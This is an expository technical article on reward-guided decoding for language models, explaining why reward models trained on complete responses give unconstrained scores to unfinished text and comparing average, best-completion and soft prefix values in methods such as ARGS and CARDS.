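# Scoring unfinished text with reward models trained on complete responses

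## Why is a reward model asked to judge unfinished text?

Reward-guided decoding steers a language model as it writes, without changing the model itself. A second network, the reward model, scores each candidate continuation, and the decoding program favours those with higher scores. Most reward models are trained only on finished responses, but nearly everything they score during decoding is unfinished, such as the opening words of an answer, half a sentence, or a derivation that has not reached its result. The score for a fragment may not indicate how the answer will turn out, and the method's usefulness depends heavily on whether it does.

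### Text, one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks the next token, and the model runs again with that token added to the text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Generation ends when the rule picks a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit.

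The prompt plus whatever part of the response already exists is the *prefix*. Writing $y_{1:t-1}$ for the first $t-1$ tokens of a response $y$ that has $T$ tokens in all, the probability of the whole response is a product of one-token probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

The subscript "ref", for reference, marks the base model, the frozen language model whose output someone wants to improve. In this basic loop, no later step revises an earlier token, so a bad opening stays in the text.

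### What a reward model learns

A base model's probabilities reflect its training text, and probable text is not always good. To get a signal about quality, developers collect preference pairs. A person or another language model reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Here $y_w$ (winner) denotes the preferred response and $y_l$ (loser) denotes the rejected one.

The usual way to turn such pairs into scores goes back to Bradley and Terry, who proposed a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the modern form by writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any real number. The winning probability then becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training a reward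 model means adjusting $r$ until the recorded preferences become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the *Bradley-Terry loss* over all pairs:

$$L(x, y_w, y_l) = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the two responses get equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss rises to 2.13. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, and this effect weakens as its lead grows.

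The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3.2 therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

A reward model is normally a language model with its output layer replaced. At every token, the network computes a hidden state, a long vector that encodes the text up to that point. A small linear layer turns one of these vectors into a single number. The standard implementation uses the vector at the last real token, usually the end-of-sequence marker. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the vector at the last position encodes the whole response. The layer could produce a number at any other position too. *Reward Models Are Secretly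 Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) points out that standard practice discards those other outputs, both in training and in use, and keeps only the score for the whole response.

A network of this kind can be called a *complete-response reward model*. Many papers say "outcome reward model" instead, but that name can also refer to a verifier for mathematics or code whose loss applies at every token, with each token labeled by whether the final answer was correct. Unlike a complete-response reward model, such a verifier has had some training on prefixes.

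### The distribution that decoding aims for

Once $r$ exists, an obvious idea is to look for the response with the highest score. But a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and the highest-scoring string overall may well be peculiar text that happens to exploit its errors. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for straying from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

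Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts against that distance. This problem has an exact solution, which Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, take as the standard against which to hold decoding methods:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y')\big)$$

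In words: multiply each response's base probability by $\exp(\beta r)$, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one. Suppose a prompt had only three possible responses, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$ the target probabilities come out at about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The rarest response more than triples its share without taking over. At $\beta = 0$ the base model comes back unchanged, and a very large $\beta$ puts almost everything on the response with the highest reward. (Some papers put $\beta$ underneath and write $\exp(r/\beta)$, in which case a large $\beta$ means weak steering.)

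The arithmetic is easy with three responses but infeasible in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a length of 128 already give more than $10^{576}$ sequences. Going token by token does not avoid the sum, because working out how much $\pi^{*}$ favours a particular next token requires adding up the weights of all the finished responses that could follow it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that the exact next-token distribution requires this sum and that none of the token-level methods computes it.

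Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can approximate $\pi^{*}$ by fine-tuning a copy of the base model so that its weights encode the preferences. This is expensive, and developers may have to repeat it for a new base model, group of users or safety requirement. Steering at decoding time leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The reward model can be much smaller than the model it steers, and an operator can replace it without retraining anything else.

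### Best-of-N scores only finished text

The simplest decoding-time method is *best-of-N*. The program draws $N$ complete responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from the base model, runs the reward model once on each, and returns the response with the highest $r(x, y_i)$. A larger $N$ raises the expected reward of the returned response but requires generating more text. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) starts from this trade-off.

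Best-of-N also optimises the penalised objective above asymptotically, according to a proof by Yang and colleagues cited in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025). And it gives the reward model the kind of input that its training covered, a finished response to compare with other finished responses to the same prompt. The model's scores for finished text can still be wrong, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with the textbook, cautions that a larger $N$ can make it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

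The drawback is wasted computation. Suppose that one percent of the base model's responses to some prompt are good. Twenty draws then contain at least one good response only about 18% of the time, and the program writes all twenty to the end, including the ones that went wrong in their first sentence. Scoring unfinished text is attractive because, if the reward model could recognise a bad opening, the program could drop that response there and use the computation elsewhere.

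### ARGS scores every next token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, moved the reward model inside the generation loop. The name stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search. At each step the program does the following:

1. It runs the base model on the prefix and keeps the $k$ most probable next tokens.
2. It appends each of these candidates to the prefix, which gives $k$ slightly longer texts.
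3. It runs the reward model on each of the $k$ texts.
4. It computes a combined score for each candidate $v$, adding $w$ times the reward to the base model's own output for that token:

$$s(v) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) + w \cdot r\big(x, [y_{1:t-1}, v]\big)$$

5. It selects one candidate, appends it for good, and starts again from step 1.

Khanov and colleagues define the first term only as the base model's output for the token, while Rashid and colleagues write it as the logarithm of the token's probability. Raw output scores differ from log-probabilities only by a constant shared by all the candidates, so using either gives the same selection. The weight $w$ sets how strongly the reward influences the selection. At $w = 0$, the greedy version is ordinary greedy decoding.

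ARGS-greedy selects the candidate with the highest $s(v)$, while ARGS-stochastic samples among the $k$ candidates with probability proportional to $\exp(s(v)/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how random the draw is. For their main experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Khanov and colleagues used $k = 10$ and $w = 1.5$, with at most 128 new tokens per response.

In an invented example of one step, the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a wool rug?", the response so far is "Start by", and $k$ is 3. For simplicity, each candidate word is one token.

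| Candidate | Base probability | Log-probability | Reward for the longer text | 1.5 × reward | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scrubbing | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.4 | −0.60 | −1.29 |
| blotting | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.45 |
| calling | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −1.31 |

Greedy decoding with the base model alone would write "scrubbing". ARGS-greedy writes "blotting", which is better for the rug. With sampling at $\tau = 1$, the probabilities change from 50, 30 and 20 percent to about 23, 54 and 23 percent.

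The three texts "Start by scrubbing", "Start by blotting" and "Start by calling" are *sibling prefixes*: they share everything except the last token. Adding 5 to all three rewards would change nothing, so the rewards affect the choice only through their differences, and even small differences can matter. The base model's lead for "scrubbing" over "blotting" is $\log(0.50/0.30) \approx 0.51$, and at $w = 1.5$ a reward gap of 0.34 is enough to cancel it. If the reward model had returned 0.8 for "calling" instead of 0.2, the response would have recommended calling someone. That error of 0.6 in one score would have affected every later step, because each step builds on the text already chosen.

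The price of all this is $k$ reward-model calls per token. Khanov and colleagues give the cost of a step on a text of $t$ tokens as

$$T(t) = T_{\text{LM}}(t) + k \cdot T_r(t+1)$$

where the terms are the running times of the base model and of the reward model. Both networks can reuse their computations for earlier tokens, so each call after the first step has to process only one new token. Total cost still grows with the square of the text's length, as in ordinary decoding, but with an extra factor of $k$. At $k = 10$ a response of 128 tokens takes 1,280 reward-model calls. Best-of-10 makes only ten, though each of those reads a whole response, so the reward model gets through about the same number of response tokens either way. What ARGS saves is base-model work, since the base model writes one response and not ten.

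### The rule is still in use, and so is its weak step

The ARGS formula was still in use in 2026, after the models it was first tested on had been superseded. In a paper that year on adding safety constraints to decoding, Chittepu and colleagues gave the general form of a token-level method as the base model's log-probability for the candidate token plus $w$ times the reward for the prefix with that token attached. This is the ARGS rule, the same $s(v)$ as in step 4 above. They group six papers from 2023 to 2025 under this form and say the methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate the scoring signal $r(x, y_{1:t})$. They also ran ARGS as one of their decoders. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a broader overview, likewise presents ARGS and related methods as ways to guide token choice by scoring partial continuations.

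Part of the formula's appeal is that it resembles the target distribution. Sampling with $\tau = 1$ gives each candidate a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(w\,r)$, with $w$ in place of $\beta$. Rashid and colleagues explain that the normaliser is no longer a problem, because it sums over possible next tokens instead of possible responses. But $r$ is applied to a finished response in the target distribution and to a prefix in the token-level rule, so the same letter may stand for quite different quantities.

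Khanov and colleagues trained the ARGS reward model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 112,000 training examples, each with a prompt and two full responses, one of which a crowd worker preferred. At decoding time, in step 3 of the ARGS procedure, the same model scores unfinished text such as "Start by blotting". At most one of the $k$ candidates at each decoding step can be the end-of-sequence token, so with $k = 10$ at least nine in ten calls to the model score unfinished text.

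The model still returns a score for unfinished text, because the linear layer turns any hidden state into a number, and that number looks like every other reward. But the layer is now applied to the hidden state at an ordinary word, where the training loss never evaluated its output. The training data also has no pairs that rank one opening against another. "Start by blotting", for example, could continue into careful instructions or into advice to follow up with bleach. Rashid and colleagues identify this step as the flaw in the method, and they prove that the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses does not constrain the score a reward model gives a prefix.

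## What does training on complete responses say about prefixes?

Rashid and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine prefix scores. If a reward model $r$ minimises this loss on full responses, then for a prompt $x$ and a prefix $y_{1:i}$ that stops before the end of the response, $r(x, y_{1:i})$ may be any real number.

The proof treats a score as a running total. If $\rho_j$ is the contribution of token $j$, then

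$$r(x, y_{1:i}) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \rho_j$$

Training on complete responses determines the difference between the total scores of responses to the same prompt, but not the subtotals for their prefixes. Suppose a three-token response scores 2. Its tokens could contribute 0, 0 and 2, or 2, 0 and 0, or 5, −4 and 1, and the two-token prefix would then score 0, 2 or 1, respectively. There are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many sets of prefix scores fit the same full-response scores.

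The proof does not need the running total. Nikulkov defines a token's contribution as the score after that token minus the score before it, with the empty response scored at zero, so the contributions add up to the complete response's score whatever the intermediate scores are. The proof depends instead on the loss formula, which contains $r(x,y_w)$ and $r(x,y_l)$ and no other scores. Changing the score of an unfinished text therefore does not change any term of the loss.

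The wine-stain example shows what this freedom can do to decoding. Imagine three reward models that agree on every finished response. All three give 2 to a good answer that opens with "Start by blotting" and 0 to a worse one that opens with "Start by scrubbing", so each has a loss of 0.13 on that pair. They differ only in their scores for the two openings. With the base probabilities from before (0.50 for "scrubbing", 0.30 for "blotting") and $w = 1.5$, ARGS-greedy behaves as follows:

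| Model | Score, "Start by scrubbing" | Score, "Start by blotting" | Combined, scrubbing | Combined, blotting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0.5 | −1.29 | −0.45 | blotting |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −1.20 | scrubbing |
| C | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.09 | −1.95 | scrubbing |

Model B's prefix scores provide no guidance, and model C's lead away from the better answer. The usual checks would not distinguish the three models, because training loss, pairwise accuracy on held-out responses and best-of-N selections all depend only on scores for complete responses, which are identical across the models.

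### Zero until the last token

Rashid and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an extreme version of model B that returns zero for every unfinished text and the ordinary reward for a finished one. It fits the preference data as well as any other minimiser of the loss. But when a decoding program uses it, the program adds $w \cdot 0$ to every candidate, so the next-token probabilities stay exactly those of the base model until the response is about to end. The target distribution $\pi^*$, by contrast, generally changes the probabilities at every position. An ARGS run of 128 tokens with $k = 10$ would make 1,280 reward-model calls with almost no effect on the response.

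Even the last step would go wrong in this example. When the end-of-sequence token is among the candidates, it receives $w$ times the reward of the finished response, while the other candidates receive zero. A positive reward therefore makes stopping more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. But training depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 3 to the reward of every finished response would fit the preferences equally well and could turn a program that puts off stopping into one that stops early. If the response reaches its length limit before the end-of-sequence token becomes a candidate, the reward model has no influence.

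### What the theorem leaves open

In their abstract, Rashid and colleagues write that reward models trained on full sequences "are not compatible with scoring partial sequences". The theorem supports only the weaker claim that some of the functions that minimise the loss give useless prefix scores. Every possible set of prefix scores is compatible with minimal loss only if the model can score each text independently of every other, as a lookup table can.

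In practice, a neural network can't score fragments independently of complete responses. It uses the same weights for every text, so a training step that lowers the score of one insulting answer also changes the scores of texts with similar hidden states, and some of those texts are fragments. If a reward model has learned to score insults low, it will probably give a low score to half a sentence that already contains one. Minimisers such as model C exist, but training is very unlikely to produce one.

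The zero-until-the-end model is harder to rule out. When every training response ends with the same end-of-sequence token, the network can easily use that token to distinguish finished text from unfinished text. Hidden states at that token may differ considerably from those at ordinary words, so what the linear layer has learned about end-of-sequence states may not apply to the others.

The training data can also constrain the scores of some prefixes, because preference datasets contain short responses. "Blot it with cold water." may be one complete answer and the opening of another. If the training text has no end marker, these are the same string, so the loss constrains the prefix's score and the theorem does not apply to it. With an end marker, they differ by one token, so the short answer can influence the prefix's score only through generalisation.

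Truncation has a similar effect. Nikulkov, for instance, capped responses at 1,024 tokens during training. A training program can enforce a cap by dropping long examples or by cutting them short. If it cuts them, the network trains on some texts that break off mid-sentence. But these fragments would all be very long, so they would probably teach the network little about a response of only three words.

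Generalisation makes prefix scores systematic, but they can be systematically wrong. A network that has learned to give incomplete answers low scores may give every prefix a low score for being incomplete, however well it could continue.

The most direct test of whether the theorem matters in practice would be to train the same reward model several times on the same pairs, varying the random seed. If training leaves prefix scores undetermined, copies that agree on complete responses should disagree on prefixes. If they agree on prefixes too, something is determining those scores, though the copies could still share an error.

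Testing whether prefix scores are useful requires a different measurement. A simple one is to cut both responses of a labeled pair at the same point and count how often the opening of the preferred response gets the higher score. Accuracy near 50% would mean that the scores carry no information about which answer is better. Much higher accuracy would be encouraging but insufficient, because two responses in a preference dataset usually differ in many words, while reward-guided decoding compares sibling prefixes that may differ in only one. A test closer to decoding would sample many completions of each sibling, score the finished texts, and check whether siblings with higher prefix scores lead to higher rewards on average.

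### The network has room for a prefix value

Most current reward models use causal attention, so the output at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Nikulkov points out that this suits them to predicting the final reward from a prefix, since such a prediction must use only the tokens in the prefix. It also means that the score for "Start by blotting" is the same whether the network processes that fragment alone or processes a full answer that begins with it and the score is taken at "blotting". A single pass over a finished response therefore gives a score for every prefix.

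The intermediate outputs have no training signal. The score at token $i$ is $u \cdot h_i$, where $h_i$ is the hidden state at that token and $u$ holds the weights of the linear layer, but the loss uses only the score at the final token, $u \cdot h_T$.

Training does affect earlier positions indirectly. The reward model is a transformer, which computes hidden states in a stack of layers. The last position attends to the lower-layer states of earlier positions, so training shapes those states to be useful to later positions. But $h_i$ comes from the top layer, and no later position uses it. At every position before the last, $h_i$ is a by-product of weights that training adjusted for other purposes.

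A network's lower layers may still hold good information about a half-written answer even when its prefix score is poor. If so, some further training on prefixes could make that information available without changing the architecture.

Causal attention is common but not universal. Rashid and colleagues built the reward models for their summarisation and dialogue experiments on DeBERTa-v3-large, in which every position attends to the whole input, including later words. An output taken partway through a full response would therefore depend on text that does not exist yet during decoding, so the program has to rerun the network on each fragment. Theorem 1 covers both kinds of network because its proof does not depend on the architecture.

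### Bare prefixes and closed prefixes

A decoding program can send a reward model an unfinished response as it stands, for example "Start by blotting", or with the end-of-sequence token appended. The two resulting scores mean different things, even though the inputs differ by only one token.

When every training response ends with an end marker, as Nikulkov assumes, a bare prefix is unlike the training inputs, and nothing in it indicates that the text stops there. If the training responses had no end marker, a bare prefix has the same form as a complete response, and the two queries are the same.

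Closing the prefix makes it formally a complete response, so the linear layer applies to the kind of hidden state it was trained on. But an accurate reward model should score this response badly, because it consists only of the words "Start by blotting". The score estimates how good the text would be if it stopped there, whereas decoding requires an estimate of how good the text could become.

Scoring a prefix as if it were a complete response can distort the choice between single tokens. Suppose the response has reached "Blot the stain with a cloth" and the candidates are a full stop and the word "soaked". Ending the response at the full stop gives a short but passable answer, while ending it at "soaked" gives a broken sentence, even though that word might lead to the better advice to use cold water. The scores would therefore tend to favour candidates that finish the response. Cutting only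 at the ends of sentences would avoid the broken grammar, but a mathematical solution that stops after a correct first step would still have no answer.

The reward term in ARGS scores bare prefixes, with nothing after the candidate token. The illustration published with the method shows scores for strings such as "Hacking a bank account is". The exception occurs when the end-of-sequence token is among the $k$ candidates. The text ending in that token is complete, so ARGS compares one score that the reward model's training shaped with up to nine that it did not.

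*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARDS, another method that scores unfinished text. CARDS generates a short segment at a time, scores the prefix with the new segment attached, and then accepts the segment or draws another. In both the formulas and the pseudocode, the reward model receives the prefix and the segment with no end marker. Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model can approximate the average reward of the possible completions if the program cuts the text at suitable points, so they interpret a prefix's score as a forecast of the finished response's reward.

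In their experiments, longer prefixes receive higher rewards on average. This would happen if the reward model scored each prefix as though it were the whole answer, since a longer prefix is usually closer to a full answer. It would also happen if the model had a general bias towards long text, so this trend is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The network's input can also differ from the formula, because some tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, add their own markers. By default, DeBERTa's tokeniser puts a separator after the input, whether or not the text is finished, so a prefix written without an end marker in an equation may still reach the network with one.

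Li and colleagues found a related sensitivity to how text is passed to the reward model. If the base model and the reward model have different tokenisers, the decoding program must convert the base model's tokens to text, which the reward model's tokeniser then splits again. With ARGS, passing text this way lowered alignment quality and, to their surprise, made decoding faster. They suspect that splitting the text again is the cause, because an extra token from the base model does not always lengthen the reward model's token sequence, but they say they are uncertain.

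Neither Rashid and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compare bare with closed prefixes. The experiment would take little compute, requiring one reward model, a set of sibling prefixes, and enough rollouts from each to estimate its average final reward. Researchers could score every prefix in both forms and check which scores rank the siblings closer to the order of their average final rewards. They could also repeat the comparison at different cutting points, since closing a prefix probably does less damage at the end of a paragraph than in the middle of a clause.

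## What should the score of a prefix mean?

When we rank sibling prefixes by the average reward of their completions, we assume that a prefix score should measure that average. Other summaries of those rewards are possible, and they can rank the siblings differently.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two sibling prefixes, A and B. After A, the base model writes one of two endings with equal probability, and the finished responses earn rewards of 6 and −6. After B, it always writes the same ending, and the finished response earns 4. Prefix A can therefore lead to the best or the worst response, while B always leads to a fairly good one.

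### Average, best and soft value

A *prefix value* condenses the rewards of all the finished responses that a prefix can lead to into a single number. The plainest choice is the average. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value of a prefix as the expected reward when the base model writes the rest:

$$V_{\text{avg}}(y_{1:i}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{i+1:T} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\,[r(x,y)]$$

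(The notation for $V$ omits the prompt $x$, which is fixed throughout.) The average is 0 for A and 4 for B, so B ranks higher by this measure.

In their 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues argue for the reward of the best possible completion instead:

$$V_{\max}(y_{1:i}) = \max_{y_{i+1:T}} r(x,y)$$

This gives 6 for A and 4 for B, so it favours A.

The *soft value* lies between the two:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(y_{1:i}) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{y_{i+1:T} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\,[\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))]$$

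Here $\beta$ is the steering strength from the target distribution $\pi^*$. The exponential gives high rewards extra weight, and the logarithm converts the result back to the reward scale. B has only one ending, so its soft value is 4 at any $\beta$. A's soft value is $\log(0.5\,e^{6} + 0.5\,e^{-6}) \approx 5.3$ at $\beta = 1$, which puts A ahead, and about 1.7 at $\beta = 0.1$, which puts B ahead. The order changes near $\beta = 0.34$.

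As *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes, the soft value approaches the average as $\beta$ approaches zero and the maximum as $\beta$ grows. For small $\beta$, it is roughly the average plus $\beta/2$ times the variance of the rewards. The variance for A is 36, so this approximation gives 1.8 at $\beta = 0.1$, close to the exact 1.7. So when two prefixes have the same average, the one with more varied outcomes has the higher soft value, which reflects a steered decoder's ability to make the good outcomes more likely.

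An identity in *Soft Policy Optimization* equates the soft value with the maximum, over all ways of finishing the text, of expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy after A almost always writes the good ending. The reward is 6, and the penalty for removing half of the base model's probability is $\log 2 \approx 0.7$, which leaves 5.3. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for the same departure is ten times as large, so always writing the good ending would leave −0.9. The best policy writes it 77% of the time, for an expected reward of 3.2 and a penalty of 1.5, which leaves 1.7.

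For a finished response, all three values equal its reward. For an unfinished one, each value follows from the values one token later:

$$V_{\text{avg}}(y_{1:i}) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{1:i})\, V_{\text{avg}}([y_{1:i}, v])$$

$$V_{\max}(y_{1:i}) = \max_{v}\, V_{\max}([y_{1:i}, v])$$

$$V_{\text{soft}}(y_{1:i}) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{1:i}) \exp\big(\beta\, V_{\text{soft}}([y_{1:i}, v])\big)$$

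Equations of this kind are called Bellman equations. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), a paper on tree-search decoding, gives the one for the soft value. Several methods use Bellman equations to train a network to predict a prefix's value.

### The soft value makes token-by-token sampling exact

The exact next-token probabilities under $\pi^*$ depend on sums over every possible completion. The soft value reduces each sum to a single number.

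To find the probability that a response drawn from $\pi^*$ begins with $y_{1:i}$, add up the probabilities of all the responses that begin that way:

$$\pi^{*}(y_{1:i} \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \sum_{y_{i+1:T}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$$

The base probability of each response is the probability of the prefix times the probability of the completion given the prefix. The prefix's probability is the same in every term, so it moves outside the sum. What remains inside is the average of $\exp(\beta r)$ over base-model completions, which by definition equals $\exp(\beta V_{\text{soft}})$:

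$$\pi^{*}(y_{1:i} \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:i} \mid x) \exp\big(\beta\, V_{\text{soft}}(y_{1:i})\big)$$

The same formula holds for the prefix that is one token shorter. Dividing one by the other cancels $Z(x)$ and gives the probability of the next token:

$$\pi^{*}(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1}) \exp\big(\beta\,[V_{\text{soft}}(y_{1:i}) - V_{\text{soft}}(y_{1:i-1})]\big)$$

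Sampling each token from this formula therefore produces complete responses with exactly the probabilities of $\pi^*$. The result is well established. *TreeBoN* (2024), which combines tree search with best-of-N, states the same identity in logarithmic form. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) derives an equivalent result from statistics by finding the function of a prefix that makes partial texts follow the target distribution at every length.

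The soft value also determines how to divide a response's reward among its tokens. Training on complete responses does not constrain the running subtotals, but with the soft value, token $i$ contributes $V_{\text{soft}}(y_{1:i}) - V_{\text{soft}}(y_{1:i-1})$, and the contributions add up to the final reward minus the soft value of the prompt. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) cautions that an arbitrary scoring model need not satisfy this identity. The division depends on the base model and $\beta$ as well as the reward.

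ARGS has almost the same form. All candidates share the prefix $y_{1:i-1}$, so the term $V_{\text{soft}}(y_{1:i-1})$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Without it, the exact rule weights each candidate by $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\beta\, V_{\text{soft}})$, while ARGS with sampling at $\tau = 1$ weights it by $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(w\, r)$. If $w$ equals $\beta$ and the prefix score equals the soft value, ARGS samples from $\pi^*$, except that it keeps only the top $k$ tokens. An ordinary reward model's training gives no reason to expect the prefix score to equal the soft value.

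To compare the three values in this rule, suppose that the base model chooses A and B with equal probability. The finished responses with rewards 6, −6 and 4 then have base probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Reweighting them directly by $\exp(\beta r)$ gives responses that begin with A 79% of the total at $\beta = 1$ and 44% at $\beta = 0.1$. Token-by-token decoding gives the following:

| Value used for each prefix | Chance of choosing A at β = 1 | Chance of choosing A at β = 0.1 |
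|---|---|---|
| Average | 2% | 40% |
| Best completion | 88% | 55% |
| Soft value | 79% | 44% |

Only the soft value matches the target exactly. The average score of the completions is close to it under weak steering but badly wrong under strong steering, where the score of the best completion is closer.

Rejection sampling also shows why the soft value is right. As Li and colleagues explain in the background to CARDS, a program can sample from $\pi^*$ by drawing complete responses from the base model and accepting each with probability $\exp(\beta r)$ divided by the largest possible $\exp(\beta r)$. At $\beta = 1$ in the example, it always accepts the response with reward 6, accepts the one with reward 4 about 13.5% of the time, and almost never accepts the one with reward −6. It therefore accepts half of the responses that begin with A and 13.5% of those that begin with B. The soft value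 of a prefix is the logarithm of its acceptance rate, divided by $\beta$ and shifted by a constant.

### The average fits a decoder that steers only once

The average is the exact answer to a narrower problem, in which Mudgal and colleagues consider one token at a time. Their objective for the next-token distribution is the expected final reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model at the current token. They prove that the best distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\lambda V_{\text{avg}})$, where $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. But the expected reward is calculated as if the base model writes everything after the current token without help.

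In practice the decoder also steers later tokens. If it chooses A, it can later avoid the ending with reward −6, so the average of 0 is too low. Mudgal and colleagues say that their tokenwise formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level objective of RLHF.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives the condition for the two problems to have the same solution. The paper studies reinforcement learning, where the policy that generated the training data replaces the base model, but the same algebra applies here. The product of token-level targets built from average values equals the response-level target only if their accumulated normalising constants are the same for every response. Targets built from soft values give the response-level target without that condition.

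In the example with $\beta = 1$, the constant is $0.5\,e^{6} + 0.5\,e^{-6} \approx 202$ for the step after A and 1 for the step after B. Decoding with averages therefore understates the odds of A against B by a factor of about 202, which lowers A's share from 79% to 2%.

CARDS has the same gap. Li and colleagues treat an ordinary reward model's score as an estimate of the average, and their sampling rule weights each segment by the exponential of that score. Even if the reward model predicted the average perfectly, the rule would not sample from $\pi^*$, because the derivation requires the soft value at each break.

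The average is the right measure when steering stops after the prefix. A program might use the reward model once, to choose an opening paragraph, and let the base model write the rest. Opening A would then score 0 on average and opening B would score 4, so B would be the better choice unless there were some reason to take a risk on A.

### Score consistency forces ties

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, take a different approach. They do not say what number a prefix should receive. They require only that prefix scores follow the order of the complete responses, a property they call *score consistency*. A reward model has it if, for any two responses $y^1$ and $y^2$ to the same prompt, padded to equal length $T$, and for every $t$ from 1 to $T$,

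$$r(x,y^1) \ge r(x,y^2) \;\Rightarrow\; r(x,y^1_{<t}) \ge r(x,y^2_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the first $t-1$ tokens of $y$. In other words, a better response must have prefixes that score at least as well at every length.

In the example, the response with reward 6 begins with A and beats the response with reward 4, which begins with B, so prefix A must score at least as high as prefix B. But the response with reward 4 also beats the response with reward −6, which begins with A, so B must score at least as high as A. Both conditions hold only if A and B have equal scores.

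Such ties are normal. Two prefixes of the same length must tie unless every completion of one scores higher than every completion of the other. "Start by scrubbing" could continue into a warning that scrubbing ruins wool, followed by good advice, and "Start by blotting" could continue into a recommendation of bleach. The definition covers every possible response, however improbable, so one good continuation of a bad opening and one bad continuation of a good opening are enough to force a tie.

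The model that returns zero for all unfinished text passes this test. Among responses of equal length, its prefix scores are all the same, so they never reverse the order of the finished responses. A model can therefore be score-consistent even if its prefix scores provide no guidance.

Xie and colleagues prove that if a reward model is score-consistent, search guided by it can generate the highest-reward response, whether the search proceeds by tokens, chunks or sentences. At each step of the proof, suppose the search has already written the first tokens of the best response $y^*$. By score consistency, adding the next token of $y^*$ gives a score at least as high as adding any other token. Xie and colleagues conclude that the search, which takes the highest-scoring token, must select that token of $y^*$.

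This conclusion requires a unique highest score, but the inequality allows ties. In the example, A and B tie at the first step. A search that picks B ends with a reward of 4, although a response with reward 6 was available. The theorem holds in the weak sense that some way of breaking ties leads to the best response, but the scores do not determine which one.

Replacing "at least as high" with "higher" would not fix the definition. The responses with rewards 6 and −6 both begin with A, so the strict version would require A to score higher than itself. No reward model could satisfy it unless it gave all the responses to a prompt the same reward.

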